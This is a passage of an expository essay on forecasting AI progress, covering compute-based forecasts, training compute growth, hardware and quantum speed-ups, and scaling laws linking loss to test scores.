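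Cotra then assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would eventually double every two years, up to 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. Under these assumptions, a transformative model had an 8 per cent chance of arriving before 2030 and a 47 per cent chance of arriving before 2050. She chose 2050 as her median.

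### The twenty-watt objection

Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of advanced AI, attacked the whole approach in an imagined dialogue with its practitioners. He argues that the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. The brain shows how much computing power evolution needed, but evolution's methods are nothing like an engineer's.

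Yudkowsky pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy differently. He thought they use computation just as differently. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of operations at once, whereas a chip can do billions of steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one without extra operations, but the reverse is not generally possible. He was therefore confident that people who really understood intelligence could build it with less computation than the brain uses.

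The analogy shows that equal consumption is not a sufficient argument by itself. But there is independent evidence that compute matters, and no similar evidence for watts. Epoch AI notes that many of the methods behind modern AI are decades old and only became competitive when researchers had more compute. Cotra's forecast also included a term for better algorithms. Yudkowsky replied that new methods do more than reduce the compute that the old approach needs. He took her rate of algorithmic improvement to mean that researchers could have matched any AI result of 2021 with the methods of 2006 and about fifty times the compute, which he found absurd.

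Yudkowsky also pointed out that Cotra's median was thirty years away, and the writer Charles Platt had joked that AI forecasts always are. That is a reason for suspicion, though a sound method could also give thirty years. Yudkowsky's use of Moravec as a cautionary tale is less fair. In the dialogue, Moravec predicts strong AI for about 2010. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would have sufficient power by 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

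### How the forecasts turned out

IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second in 2005, within Bostrom's window for the lower estimate of the brain's computing power, and Fugaku later passed the upper estimate within its window. Software progressed more slowly than Bostrom had guessed. In 2008 he wrote that no major breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred, and he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 per cent. For about fifteen years, supercomputers exceeded Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, but nobody knew how to make them think like a brain.

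This is good evidence against the idea that brain-scale hardware is sufficient. It is weaker evidence against Moravec, who never expected anyone to use supercomputers this way and whose forecast was about cheap machines in the 2020s. Language models began to converse convincingly in that decade, but developers trained them on machines costing vastly more than $1,000, so his success seems partly due to luck.

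Cotra's forecast went wrong in the other direction. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared a later version of her model with what had happened since 2020. Cotra had expected effective compute (the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms using it) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and prices, but she assumed algorithms would become 30 per cent more efficient each year, when the true figure was about 200 per cent. The middle of her anchors is about twelve powers of ten above the 10^23 FLOP that trained GPT-3 in 2020. Effective compute would grow that much in 22 years at the rate she assumed and in 12 at the actual rate. With the corrected numbers, Crox's calculation gives human-level general AI in 2030.

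Alexander concludes that Cotra was right to treat compute as the driver of progress, but that one badly estimated number made her forecast date wrong. He also credits Yudkowsky with arguing that 2050 was too late, although the new paradigm that Yudkowsky thought might bring AI sooner had not appeared.

The corrected date is weak evidence that the brain is a good basis for forecasts. When effective compute grows about tenfold a year, an anchor that is wrong by a factor of a thousand moves the date by only three years, so almost any threshold in the middle of Cotra's range would have given a date around 2030. Alexander reports that dropping all the anchors except the most plausible one barely changes the result, and he can't tell whether the method worked or the result was luck.

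### A language model beside the brain

In one experiment, judges picked Meta's Llama-3.1-405B as the human about as often as they picked the real person. The model has 405 billion parameters, so it needs about 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At 10 tokens (about seven words) a second, it uses about 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s. This is slightly below Carlsmith's range for the brain and less than a tenth of the 10^14 FLOP/s that Bostrom thought was probably the minimum for human-level intelligence.

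Bostrom meant his minimum to cover everything a mind can do, and the brain also sees, moves a body and keeps learning from experience while it talks. If the minimum applied only to typed conversation, Llama would be a counterexample. The comparison also depends on the chosen speed. At 1,000 tokens a second, the same model would use 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, well inside Carlsmith's range, without being any more intelligent.

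The comparison reverses for training, which Meta reports took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform about 10^24 FLOP in thirty years (about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds), roughly a fortieth as much. Even the direction of this difference is uncertain, because Llama's training used about 4,000 times as much compute as thirty years of a brain at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, but less than half as much at the top.

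Neither total includes everything that went into the finished mind. A newborn's brain already has a structure that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Llama started with random parameters, but it learned from 15.6 trillion tokens of text. People wrote nearly all of that text, and Meta's figure doesn't include the work their brains did to produce it. A person reading three or four words a second, day and night, would need about 100,000 years to read it all.

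A machine can also have enough FLOP/s to run the model but too little memory. At its peak, a single V100 chip performs more than ten times the FLOP/s that Llama needs to run at 10 tokens a second. But the model's parameters take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and a V100 has at most 32 gigabytes of memory.

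## What faster chips and quantum computers speed up

The amount of calculation that a company gets from its chips depends on four things:

usable compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives enough figures to work this out for Beam, a language model that anyone can download. The company pre-trained it on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of chip that does most AI calculation). Each has a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, 18 times that of a V100. Pre-training lasted 21.9 days, but only 77 per cent of that time, about 1.46 million seconds, produced training steps that survive in the finished model. During those steps the chips averaged 18 per cent of their peak:

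6,144 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.18 × 1.46 × 10^6 ≈ 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

An estimate based on the model's parameters and training tokens gives nearly the same answer. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its parameters, 23.4 billion out of 501 billion. It trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, and at six operations per active parameter per token, the total comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

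At full speed for all 21.9 days, the chips would have performed 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Reflection AI got about 14 per cent of that. Part of the loss came from faults. The run stopped and recovered 103 times, and a typical restart took about an hour, most of it spent getting back up to speed. Towards the end the company fixed a batch of these problems, and productive time rose to 92 per cent. At that rate, and at the 21 per cent of peak that the chips reached when running steadily, the same hardware would deliver about 40 per cent more usable compute.

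Meta's Llama 3.1 training used older chips more efficiently, reaching 38 to 43 per cent of peak on Nvidia's H100, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). An H100 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, so each one delivered roughly 4 × 10^14, almost exactly what each GB300 delivered for Beam, although the GB300's peak is more than twice as high. The GB300 may still be the better chip, because Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, and these are harder to run efficiently. Nvidia reached 1.65 × 10^15 FLOP/s per GB300 on another such model, DeepSeek-V3, though record runs like this may use less precise arithmetic, which chips perform faster.

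### How fast training compute has grown

According to Epoch AI, the training compute of notable AI models has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010. For the largest language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 140 times the compute used to pre-train Beam.

Faster chips account for the smallest part of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI found that since 2018 the speed of the chips has risen 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of training runs 1.53-fold. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips contributed just over a quarter of the growth, more chips about two-fifths and longer runs about a third. Most of the growth therefore came from developers spending more money and waiting longer. The three figures multiply to 3.6 instead of the 4.2 that Epoch AI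 measured directly, because some models lack some of the data. Over five years at the measured rates, chips become less than six times as fast, while total training compute grows about 1,300-fold.

The share of a chip's peak speed that developers achieve has changed much less. Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models, which suggested an improvement of about 10 per cent a year, and it left this factor out of its breakdown. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, finds that the share varied less than twofold among large training runs over six years. It argues that engineers' improvements have mostly offset the growing overhead of communication between chips. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* records that Google trained one of the largest models of the time on 800 GPUs in 2016, and that Meta used 16,384 for its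 largest Llama model in 2024.

Training runs can't keep getting longer for many more years. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that the leading developers will reach this limit around 2027. During a run that long, a competitor can start later with better chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 4.2-fold a year to about 2.7-fold, unless developers bought chips faster to compensate.

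The world's supply of AI chips is also growing more slowly than training compute has. Since 2024, the computing capacity added each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Individual companies can grow faster than that by taking a bigger share of the supply. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its computing power grew faster, at about fourfold a year, because its chips became more efficient.

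If the fivefold trend lasted until 2030, the largest models would be trained with about 3,000 times as much compute as those in 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also cite forecasts that compute could grow 125-fold without hitting hard limits on energy, chips or data, which is only three years of growth at that rate. They are less certain whether money will limit growth. The largest training runs already cost about $500 million in computing alone, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion each.

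### Why a headline speed-up shrinks

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts taking as long as before. If a fraction p of the running time benefits from a speed-up of s, the whole job becomes faster by:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If arithmetic takes 90 per cent of a job's time and moving data takes the rest, a chip that does arithmetic 100 times faster cuts the 90 per cent to 0.9 per cent. The other 10 per cent remains, so the job takes 10.9 per cent of the original time and runs about 9 times faster. Even infinitely fast arithmetic would make it only 10 times faster. The limit is less severe when people use better hardware to attempt larger jobs, as AI developers do, because arithmetic often grows faster than the rest of the work. John Gustafson made this point in 1988 against pessimistic readings of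 Amdahl's law, which describes the limit.

Memory often does not speed up as much as arithmetic. To produce one token, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory and do about two operations with each. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A V100 reads 900 gigabytes a second, so fetching the parameters takes about 18 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.13 milliseconds at peak speed. For a single conversation, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time, and making them ten times faster would have almost no effect.

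A company can avoid much of this waste by serving many conversations at once, because the chip can then read the parameters once to produce a token for each conversation. On these figures, a V100 would need about 140 simultaneous conversations to keep its arithmetic units busy. But the model also stores about 130 kilobytes of intermediate results for every token it has processed, so a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes up a gigabyte. With the parameters also in memory, a 32-gigabyte V100 has room for about fifteen conversations of that length. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) calls this the memory capacity wall and argues that it can leave both the arithmetic units and the memory connections underused when AI agents work with long texts. Agents also return to the same text repeatedly, and Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, finds that their speed depends heavily on how well the system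 stores and reuses earlier results.

Training spreads the model over many chips, which must exchange results. Each of Reflection AI's GPUs can send about 900 gigabytes a second to others in its rack, but only about 50 to GPUs in other racks. The company therefore divided the model to keep the heaviest traffic within a rack. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the communication overhead at 10 to 15 per cent with just 64 GPUs. A further 15 to 25 per cent can be lost to waiting when four groups of chips each handle different layers of the model, because the later groups have nothing to do until the earlier ones finish. On a cluster of 512 GPUs, assigning work to machines at random can cause congestion that makes training two to three times slower.

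Small details can cause these losses. In Beam's training, one routine for rescaling numbers took up so much of each chip that the communication software had to wait. Replacing the routine cut the time per training step by 10 per cent.

A chip's peak speed can also understate the gain. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. This is probably because newer systems improved not only arithmetic but also memory and the links between chips, which had been limiting agents. Measuring how long a fixed job takes avoids both overstating and understating the gain. For example, NVIDIA's *AI Training Solutions* reports that GB300 systems trained up to 1.6 times faster on the industry benchmark MLPerf than the previous GB200 systems with the same number of chips.

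### What a developer can do with the extra speed

A developer with, say, ten times as much usable compute can apply it in at least three ways, which have different effects on what the machine can do.

One use of faster chips is to train a larger model. Because training compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, ten times the compute allows about 3.2 times as many of each. The result is a different model, which may be able to solve problems that the old one could not solve at any speed. A larger model also needs more memory. The forum writer Vladimir Nesov estimates that a model with several trillion parameters needs several terabytes across closely linked chips to run efficiently. Nvidia's older servers link 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes and its GB300 racks link about 20, so for models of this size the new racks' memory may matter more than their FLOP/s.

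Another way to use a speed-up is to let the existing model reason for longer before it answers. The parameters stay the same, but a tenfold speed-up lets the model write ten times as many intermediate steps in the same time, which improves the answer considerably on some problems. The model's design affects how much extra reasoning a speed-up allows. Epoch AI found that the delay before the first word of a reply grew with the square of the input's length for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but nearly in proportion to length for two Claude 5 models. When the delay grows with the square of the length, a machine has to be four times faster to read twice as much text in the same time.

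The developer can also run the same model on a faster machine to get the answer sooner. Given the same prompt and random choices, the faster machine produces the same words, except when rounding differences occasionally change them. Its score on a reasoning test with no time limit would not change. In an imitation test, replying faster could even make the machine easier to identify, so some experimenters add artificial typing delays.

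More chips do not always make a single answer arrive sooner. A model writes its tokens one after another, and each depends on the ones before it, so doubling the number of chips may let a company serve twice as many people without shortening anyone's wait. The extra capacity then goes into more copies of the model or more experiments. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by late 2025 the largest data centre could do more than 20 such runs every month. More experiments could lead to better algorithms later, but they do not make the model people are using now more capable.

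Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) draws a related distinction between speed and quality. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could do about 27 years of thinking in a day, which would make it formidable even though a person could have had any one of its thoughts. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and far smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals. Bostrom also describes a collective superintelligence, made up of many lesser minds working together.

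In 1993, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight. Presumably it would not, because the dog lacks the concepts and would only have more thoughts of the same kind. Speed helps most when a mind can already take every step a problem requires and lacks only time.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosophers MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), similarly argues that a group of smarter AI systems will often achieve far more than twice as many present-day systems. As an example, they cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move with the help of four strong players. They also point out that human researchers differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet in some fields the best are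 hundreds of times more productive than their colleagues.

Speed and quality are harder to separate in language models than in Vinge's dog. A developer can use faster hardware to train a better model. A model may also solve a problem by checking its work and trying several approaches when it would fail by answering at once. This improvement comes from the extra calculation and would be the same on a slower machine, though it looks like greater intelligence to an examiner who sees only the final answer.

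### How quantum computers save steps

A quantum computer performs individual operations much more slowly than an ordinary chip, but it can solve certain problems in far fewer steps. An ordinary computer could eventually solve any problem that a quantum computer can by simulating it, though the simulation usually takes an enormous amount of time or memory.

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of the two. Fully describing n qubits takes 2^n numbers called amplitudes, one for each string of n bits. Measuring the qubits gives only one of these strings, with a probability equal to the square of the size of its amplitude. Measuring an equal mixture of all possible answers would therefore give a random one, so it is misleading to say, as people often do, that a quantum computer tries every answer at once. A useful algorithm has to make the amplitudes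 of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers reinforce one another, and researchers know how to do this for only a few kinds of problem.

The largest gains come from problems with special mathematical structure. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm for factoring whole numbers whose running time grows as a modest power of the number of digits, while that of the best known ordinary methods grows almost exponentially. Simulating molecules and materials is the other main example, since they are quantum systems themselves. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) describes these two fields as the most notable of the few where researchers had established compelling end-to-end advantages.

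For problems without such structure, the gain is usually quadratic at best. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm searches for the one right answer among N possibilities. An ordinary computer checks N/2 of them on average, while Grover's algorithm needs about 0.785 × √N steps. With a million possibilities, Grover's algorithm needs about 785 steps instead of 500,000.

The algorithm starts with all million amplitudes equal to 1/1,000, which gives the right answer a one-in-a-million chance of appearing. Each step reverses the sign of the right answer's amplitude and then reflects every amplitude about the average, which at first adds about 2/1,000 to the right answer's amplitude. After 785 steps that amplitude is close to 1, and a measurement will almost certainly find the right answer. Further steps make the amplitude shrink again. In 1997 Charles Bennett and three colleagues published a proof that no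 quantum algorithm can do fundamentally better on an unstructured search.

The quadratic speedup from Grover's algorithm would make little difference to a search through every possible program. If quantum operations were as fast and cheap as ordinary ones, the compute used in the largest training runs would be enough to search all programs of about 172 bits (21 characters of text) instead of 86. Finding a 1,000-bit program at 10^18 steps a second would still take about 10^115 times the age of the universe.

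### The overhead of correcting errors

Quantum operations are slow and require a lot of hardware because qubits are prone to error. A good physical qubit makes an error about once in a thousand operations, and useful algorithms need billions of operations. Engineers therefore spread the information of one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical qubits and repeatedly check for errors.

Google reported in 2024 that its Willow chip had combined 101 physical qubits into one logical qubit, which had an error about once every 700 rounds of checking. Each increase in the code's size roughly halved the error rate. In earlier devices, adding qubits had often added more errors than the code removed. If this improvement continued at the same rate, a logical qubit that failed once in ten billion rounds would need about 5,000 physical qubits. Better physical qubits would reduce that number.

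The checking also slows the quantum computer down, which can wipe out a quadratic gain. Suppose that testing one possible answer takes 1,000 operations. An ordinary chip doing 10^14 operations a second tests 10^11 answers a second. A quantum computer that needs 10 microseconds for each error-corrected operation tests 100 a second. Grover's algorithm needs far fewer tests, so the quantum computer is faster if the search is large enough, but the break-even point is about 2.5 × 10^18 possible answers, which would take either machine nearly five months. Against 10,000 ordinary chips working in parallel, the break-even search would take about 3,900 years.

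The physicist Ryan Babbush and colleagues at Google reached a similar conclusion from detailed designs in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2021). They found that quadratic speed-ups would not be enough on early error-corrected machines, even if operations became more than ten times faster, but that fourth-power speed-ups looked much more practical.

An exponential gain can easily justify the overhead. In 2025 Craig Gidney, also at Google, estimated that fewer than a million noisy qubits could factor a 2,048-bit number, the size used to protect much internet traffic, in under a week. Such a machine would seriously threaten some kinds of encryption but would have almost no bearing on conversation or reasoning, which do not depend on factoring large numbers.

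### Loading the data and reading the answer

Machine learning relies heavily on linear algebra, and in 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd found a quantum algorithm that seemed to offer an exponential speedup there. It solves a system of N linear equations in time that grows roughly with the logarithm of N. The solution to a million equations fits in about 20 qubits. Dozens of proposals for quantum machine learning followed.

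Scott Aaronson's *Read the fine print* (2015) sets out four conditions for such a gain. The quantum computer must load the numbers in b quickly, because reading a million numbers one by one already takes a million steps. It must also apply the matrix A efficiently, which is possible if, for example, most of A's entries are zero. A must be well-conditioned, meaning that small changes in b don't cause huge changes in the solution. Finally, the user must need only limited information about x, because the algorithm leaves the solution in the amplitudes of the qubits, where a measurement reveals only a little of it. Recovering all million numbers would take at least a million runs. Someone who meets all four conditions still has to show that no ordinary algorithm can do as well on the same problem.

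Loading would be a particular problem for language models because they learn from so much text. At 10 microseconds a token, loading the 15 trillion tokens that trained the smaller Llama model would take nearly five years, before any learning began. Some proposals assume a quantum memory that holds all the data and can supply it in combination. But Zhao and colleagues note that keeping such a memory free of errors would take so much ordinary computing equipment that it could often solve the problem without the quantum computer.

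Several claims of quantum speedup have also weakened when researchers found better ordinary algorithms. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products that was exponentially faster than any ordinary algorithm known at the time. Two years later Ewin Tang, an 18-year-old student whom Aaronson was supervising, tried to prove that no ordinary algorithm could match it and instead found one that nearly did.

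Tang noticed that the quantum algorithm depended on storing customers' preferences in a special data structure. An ordinary computer with the same structure can quickly pick entries at random, with large entries more likely to come up. Since most people's tastes follow a few broad patterns, a small sample is enough to make a good recommendation. The quantum algorithm may still be faster, but the gain is no longer exponential. Tang and others soon ruled out the exponential gains claimed for several related tasks, including finding the main patterns in a data set and solving some systems of equations. The method works only when a few patterns account for most of the data, so it doesn't apply to every proposed quantum algorithm. Tang's first version was too slow for practical use, but it was enough to refute the claim of an exponential advantage.

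### Quantum results from 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Google used its Willow quantum chip to measure how a small disturbance spreads through a quantum system. The measurement took about two hours, and the company estimated that the supercomputer Frontier would need about three years, or 13,000 times as long. Another quantum computer can check the answer, which was not practical for some earlier demonstrations. The speed-up is impressive, but it applies to simulating physics, where people already expected quantum computers to do well.

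The strongest quantum result for machine learning on everyday data, published by Zhao and colleagues in April 2026, is a saving in memory. They proved that a small quantum computer can sort items into two classes, or find the main pattern in a data set, with far less memory than an ordinary computer needs. The number of qubits required grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size, while the memory an ordinary computer needs grows almost in proportion to that size.

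Their method avoids storing the data. The machine uses each example to rotate the qubits slightly, then discards it. After enough examples, the rotations add up to a good approximation of the operation that algorithms like the 2009 one require. The number of examples needed grows with the square of the number of times the algorithm uses that operation. A second technique extracts a compact ordinary model, which can make predictions without a quantum computer. The method therefore deals with both the loading and the reading problems on Aaronson's list. A discovery like Tang's could not remove the gain, because the proof covers every ordinary algorithm that stays within the memory limit.

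The limit does not apply to an ordinary machine with enough memory. Zhao and colleagues say that such a machine would take a comparable number of steps and might finish sooner, because its operations are faster. In their simulations on film reviews and on gene activity in single cells, fewer than 60 logical qubits replaced up to a million times as many stored numbers. That is at most 60 million numbers, which take up about 240 megabytes and would fit on a cheap phone. The saving would matter only for far larger data sets, and Zhao and colleagues expect that machines with hundreds of logical qubits could outperform even extremely large ordinary systems on such tasks. They calculated the quantum performance from theory and did not test it on a quantum device. The tasks are also much simpler than training a language model, so the result gives little reason to expect a quantum computer to converse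 or reason better.

Quantum computers could contribute to AI less directly, by producing data. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that even simple models running on ordinary computers can solve some difficult problems about quantum systems if they are first given examples with the right answers. A quantum computer could produce those examples, and the model could then be trained entirely on ordinary chips. A model trained this way might become much better at chemistry, because it would learn from information that is impractical to compute on ordinary chips.

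### Wafer-scale, optical and brain-like chips

Other new designs keep ordinary computation but change how the hardware performs it. Their measured gains are mostly in speed and energy use.

The American company Cerebras makes a chip about 21 centimetres across from an entire silicon wafer and puts 44 gigabytes of memory directly on it. The chip can read this memory about 7,000 times as fast as an H100 reads its own. When Cerebras launched a service for running language models in 2024, it reported 1,800 tokens a second for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, about 20 times the speed of services that used GPUs. Users gained much less speed than the memory did, which is broadly what Amdahl's law predicts. Later that year Cerebras ran the 405-billion-parameter Llama at 969 tokens a second, nearly a hundred times the 10 tokens a second of human conversation. The extra speed does not make the model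 more intelligent, but the model could do far more reasoning before a person noticed a pause.

Optical chips multiply using light, which can carry many signals at once and loses little energy on the way. In 2025 the company Lightmatter described an optical processor in *Nature* that ran standard image and language networks almost as accurately as electronic chips do. It performed 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts. That is 0.8 trillion operations a second per watt, which is less efficient than the roughly 1.4 trillion of an H100, an electronic chip, at its peak. Converting signals between light and electricity uses much of the energy, as do the memory and control circuits, which are still electronic.

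Neuromorphic chips copy features of the brain, such as keeping memory next to the circuits that calculate, or staying inactive until a signal arrives. IBM's NorthPole, which takes the first approach, classified images in 2023 with 25 times less energy and 22 times less delay than a GPU made with comparable manufacturing technology. It can only run networks that other machines have trained. Intel's Loihi 2 uses both approaches. In early tests by Steven Abreu and colleagues (2025), a language model specially designed for Loihi 2 produced up to three times as many tokens per second as conventional models on a small GPU, with half the energy. The model had only 370 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as the largest Llama, so it is hard to tell whether the advantage would hold for models large enough to do well on reasoning or imitation tests.

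## How training compute translates into general ability

The most predictable result of training a model with more compute is a lower loss, meaning a smaller average error in predicting the next token. A lower loss usually brings higher test scores, and models that score well on one test tend to score well on others, which is the main evidence that they have anything like general ability. The effect of compute is harder to predict for test scores than for loss, and harder still for general ability.

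Researchers measure loss on text that the model did not train on. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token probability p, its loss there is −ln(p), so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one tenth gives a loss of 2.30. The model's loss is the average over many positions. A loss of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among e^2, or about 7.4, equally likely tokens.

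### How loss falls as compute grows

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls as a power law of model size, amount of data and training compute. In a power law, every doubling cuts the loss by the same percentage. Some of the trends held over more than seven powers of ten, and the depth and width of the network made little difference within a wide range. This is still among the best evidence that more compute helps when all else is fixed. But the gains are small, since doubling the model or the data lowers the loss by only a few per cent (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

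Kaplan and his co-workers also calculated how to divide a compute budget. They recommended that model size grow as compute to the power 0.73 and data as compute to the power 0.27. A developer with 100 times the compute would train a model about 29 times larger on only 3.5 times as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, dates from this period.

Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned that advice. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times the compute should use ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens. They then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens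 per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the new rule and reviews explanations for the disagreement. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in counting and tuning. Kaplan's team, for instance, left some parameters out of their count and did not adjust the training settings for each model size.

Hoffmann's team summarised their results in a formula with five constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, corrected the constants, which gives:

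loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ D^0.3658

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The term with N is the error from using a network of limited size, and the term with D is the error from learning from a limited amount of text. The constant 1.8172 is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because people can continue most sentences in several ways.

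Without the original data, Besiroglu's team recovered 240 data points from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. The published formula fitted these points badly, partly because of rounding and partly because Hoffmann's fitting program averaged the errors when it should have added them up, which made it stop too early. The faulty constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants imply about 20, which matches what the DeepMind team used for Chinchilla itself.

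Suppose a developer starts with Chinchilla and makes both the model and the data ten times larger. Training compute rises from 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP to 5.9 × 10^25, and the corrected formula gives these losses:

| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Error from limited size | 0.0815 | 0.0366 |
| Error from limited data | 0.0752 | 0.0324 |
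| Total loss | 1.9739 | 1.8862 |

A hundredfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by 4.4 per cent. The model's uncertainty about the next token falls from the equivalent of about 7.2 equally likely tokens to 6.6, and unlimited compute could only bring it down to 6.2. The same hundredfold increase removes 56 per cent of the loss that more compute could eliminate. Neither percentage measures how much more the larger model can do.

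Loss also depends on how a developer divides compute between model size and training data. By the same formula, GPT-3's compute would have produced a lower loss if OpenAI had used it to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. This better division would have lowered the loss about as much as using 1.6 times the compute. This figure is rough because the formula was fitted to models trained on different text.

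The formula is less reliable for models much larger than those used to fit it. With the original constants, the predicted loss of the 700-billion-parameter model is 1.806, which is below the corrected floor. Under the corrected formula, no amount of compute could reach that loss. Both sets of constants come from nearly the same experiments, and Chinchilla was already several times larger than any model in them.

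Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found that this problem is general. They fitted the formula to four published sets of training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data, by the standard method, then looked for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. Extrapolated to 300 times the largest run, the resulting formulas gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of the difference arose because the standard method had not found the best constants. But on artificial data, the estimates from two formulas that were both within 1 per cent of the best fit still differed 75-fold. The curve is nearly flat close to the floor, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. A developer can therefore be confident that a larger run will lower the loss, but much less confident about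 how large a run is needed to reach a particular target.

### From loss to test scores

People care about loss mainly because it helps to predict what a model can do. On many tests, accuracy follows an S-curve as loss falls. A weak model guesses, so its score stays near chance. Scores then climb steeply over a fairly narrow range of loss, and level off as the model runs out of questions to get wrong. Researchers usually describe this with a logistic function:

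score = g + (1 − g) ÷ (1 + e^(s × (loss − m)))

Here g is the score from guessing, m is the loss at which the model scores halfway between guessing and full marks, and s sets the steepness of the curve.

How much extra compute raises a score depends on the test, as an invented example shows. Three multiple-choice tests have four options per question, so g is 0.25, and s is 40. On a test with its midpoint at a loss of 1.95, the hundredfold increase in compute from the Chinchilla example would raise the score from 46 to 95 per cent. On a much harder test, with its midpoint at 1.83, the score would rise from 25 to 32 per cent. On an easy test, with its midpoint at 2.10, the smaller model would already score above 99 per cent, so the extra compute would seem to have had no effect.

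The way a test is marked can make a model's steady improvement look sudden. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a mark only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 50 per cent of the time answers 0.1 per cent of questions correctly. At 80 per cent accuracy per token, it answers 11 per cent correctly, and at 95 per cent, it answers 60 per cent correctly. Giving credit for partial progress removes some of these apparent jumps, but *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that some remain.

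Larger models do worse on a few tasks. Ian McKenzie and colleagues collected examples in 2023. In one, models had to end a famous saying with a different word from the usual one, and larger models were more likely to recite the original. Other researchers found that some of these declines reverse in still larger models.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often test scores follow a predictable trend. In existing data, they found a close fit to a simple law, a straight line after a suitable transformation, in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. This is a serious problem for forecasting a particular score, but weaker evidence against the value of compute, because scores can rise with scale without following a straight line.

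One difficulty in predicting test scores from loss is that loss is an average. A model that predicts code well and text about history badly can have the same average loss as a model with the opposite strengths, yet the two will get very different scores on a coding test. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the usual method assumes that average loss is enough to predict every test and that the relationship is logistic. The paper's alternative therefore uses the losses on individual tokens and the model's earlier test results.

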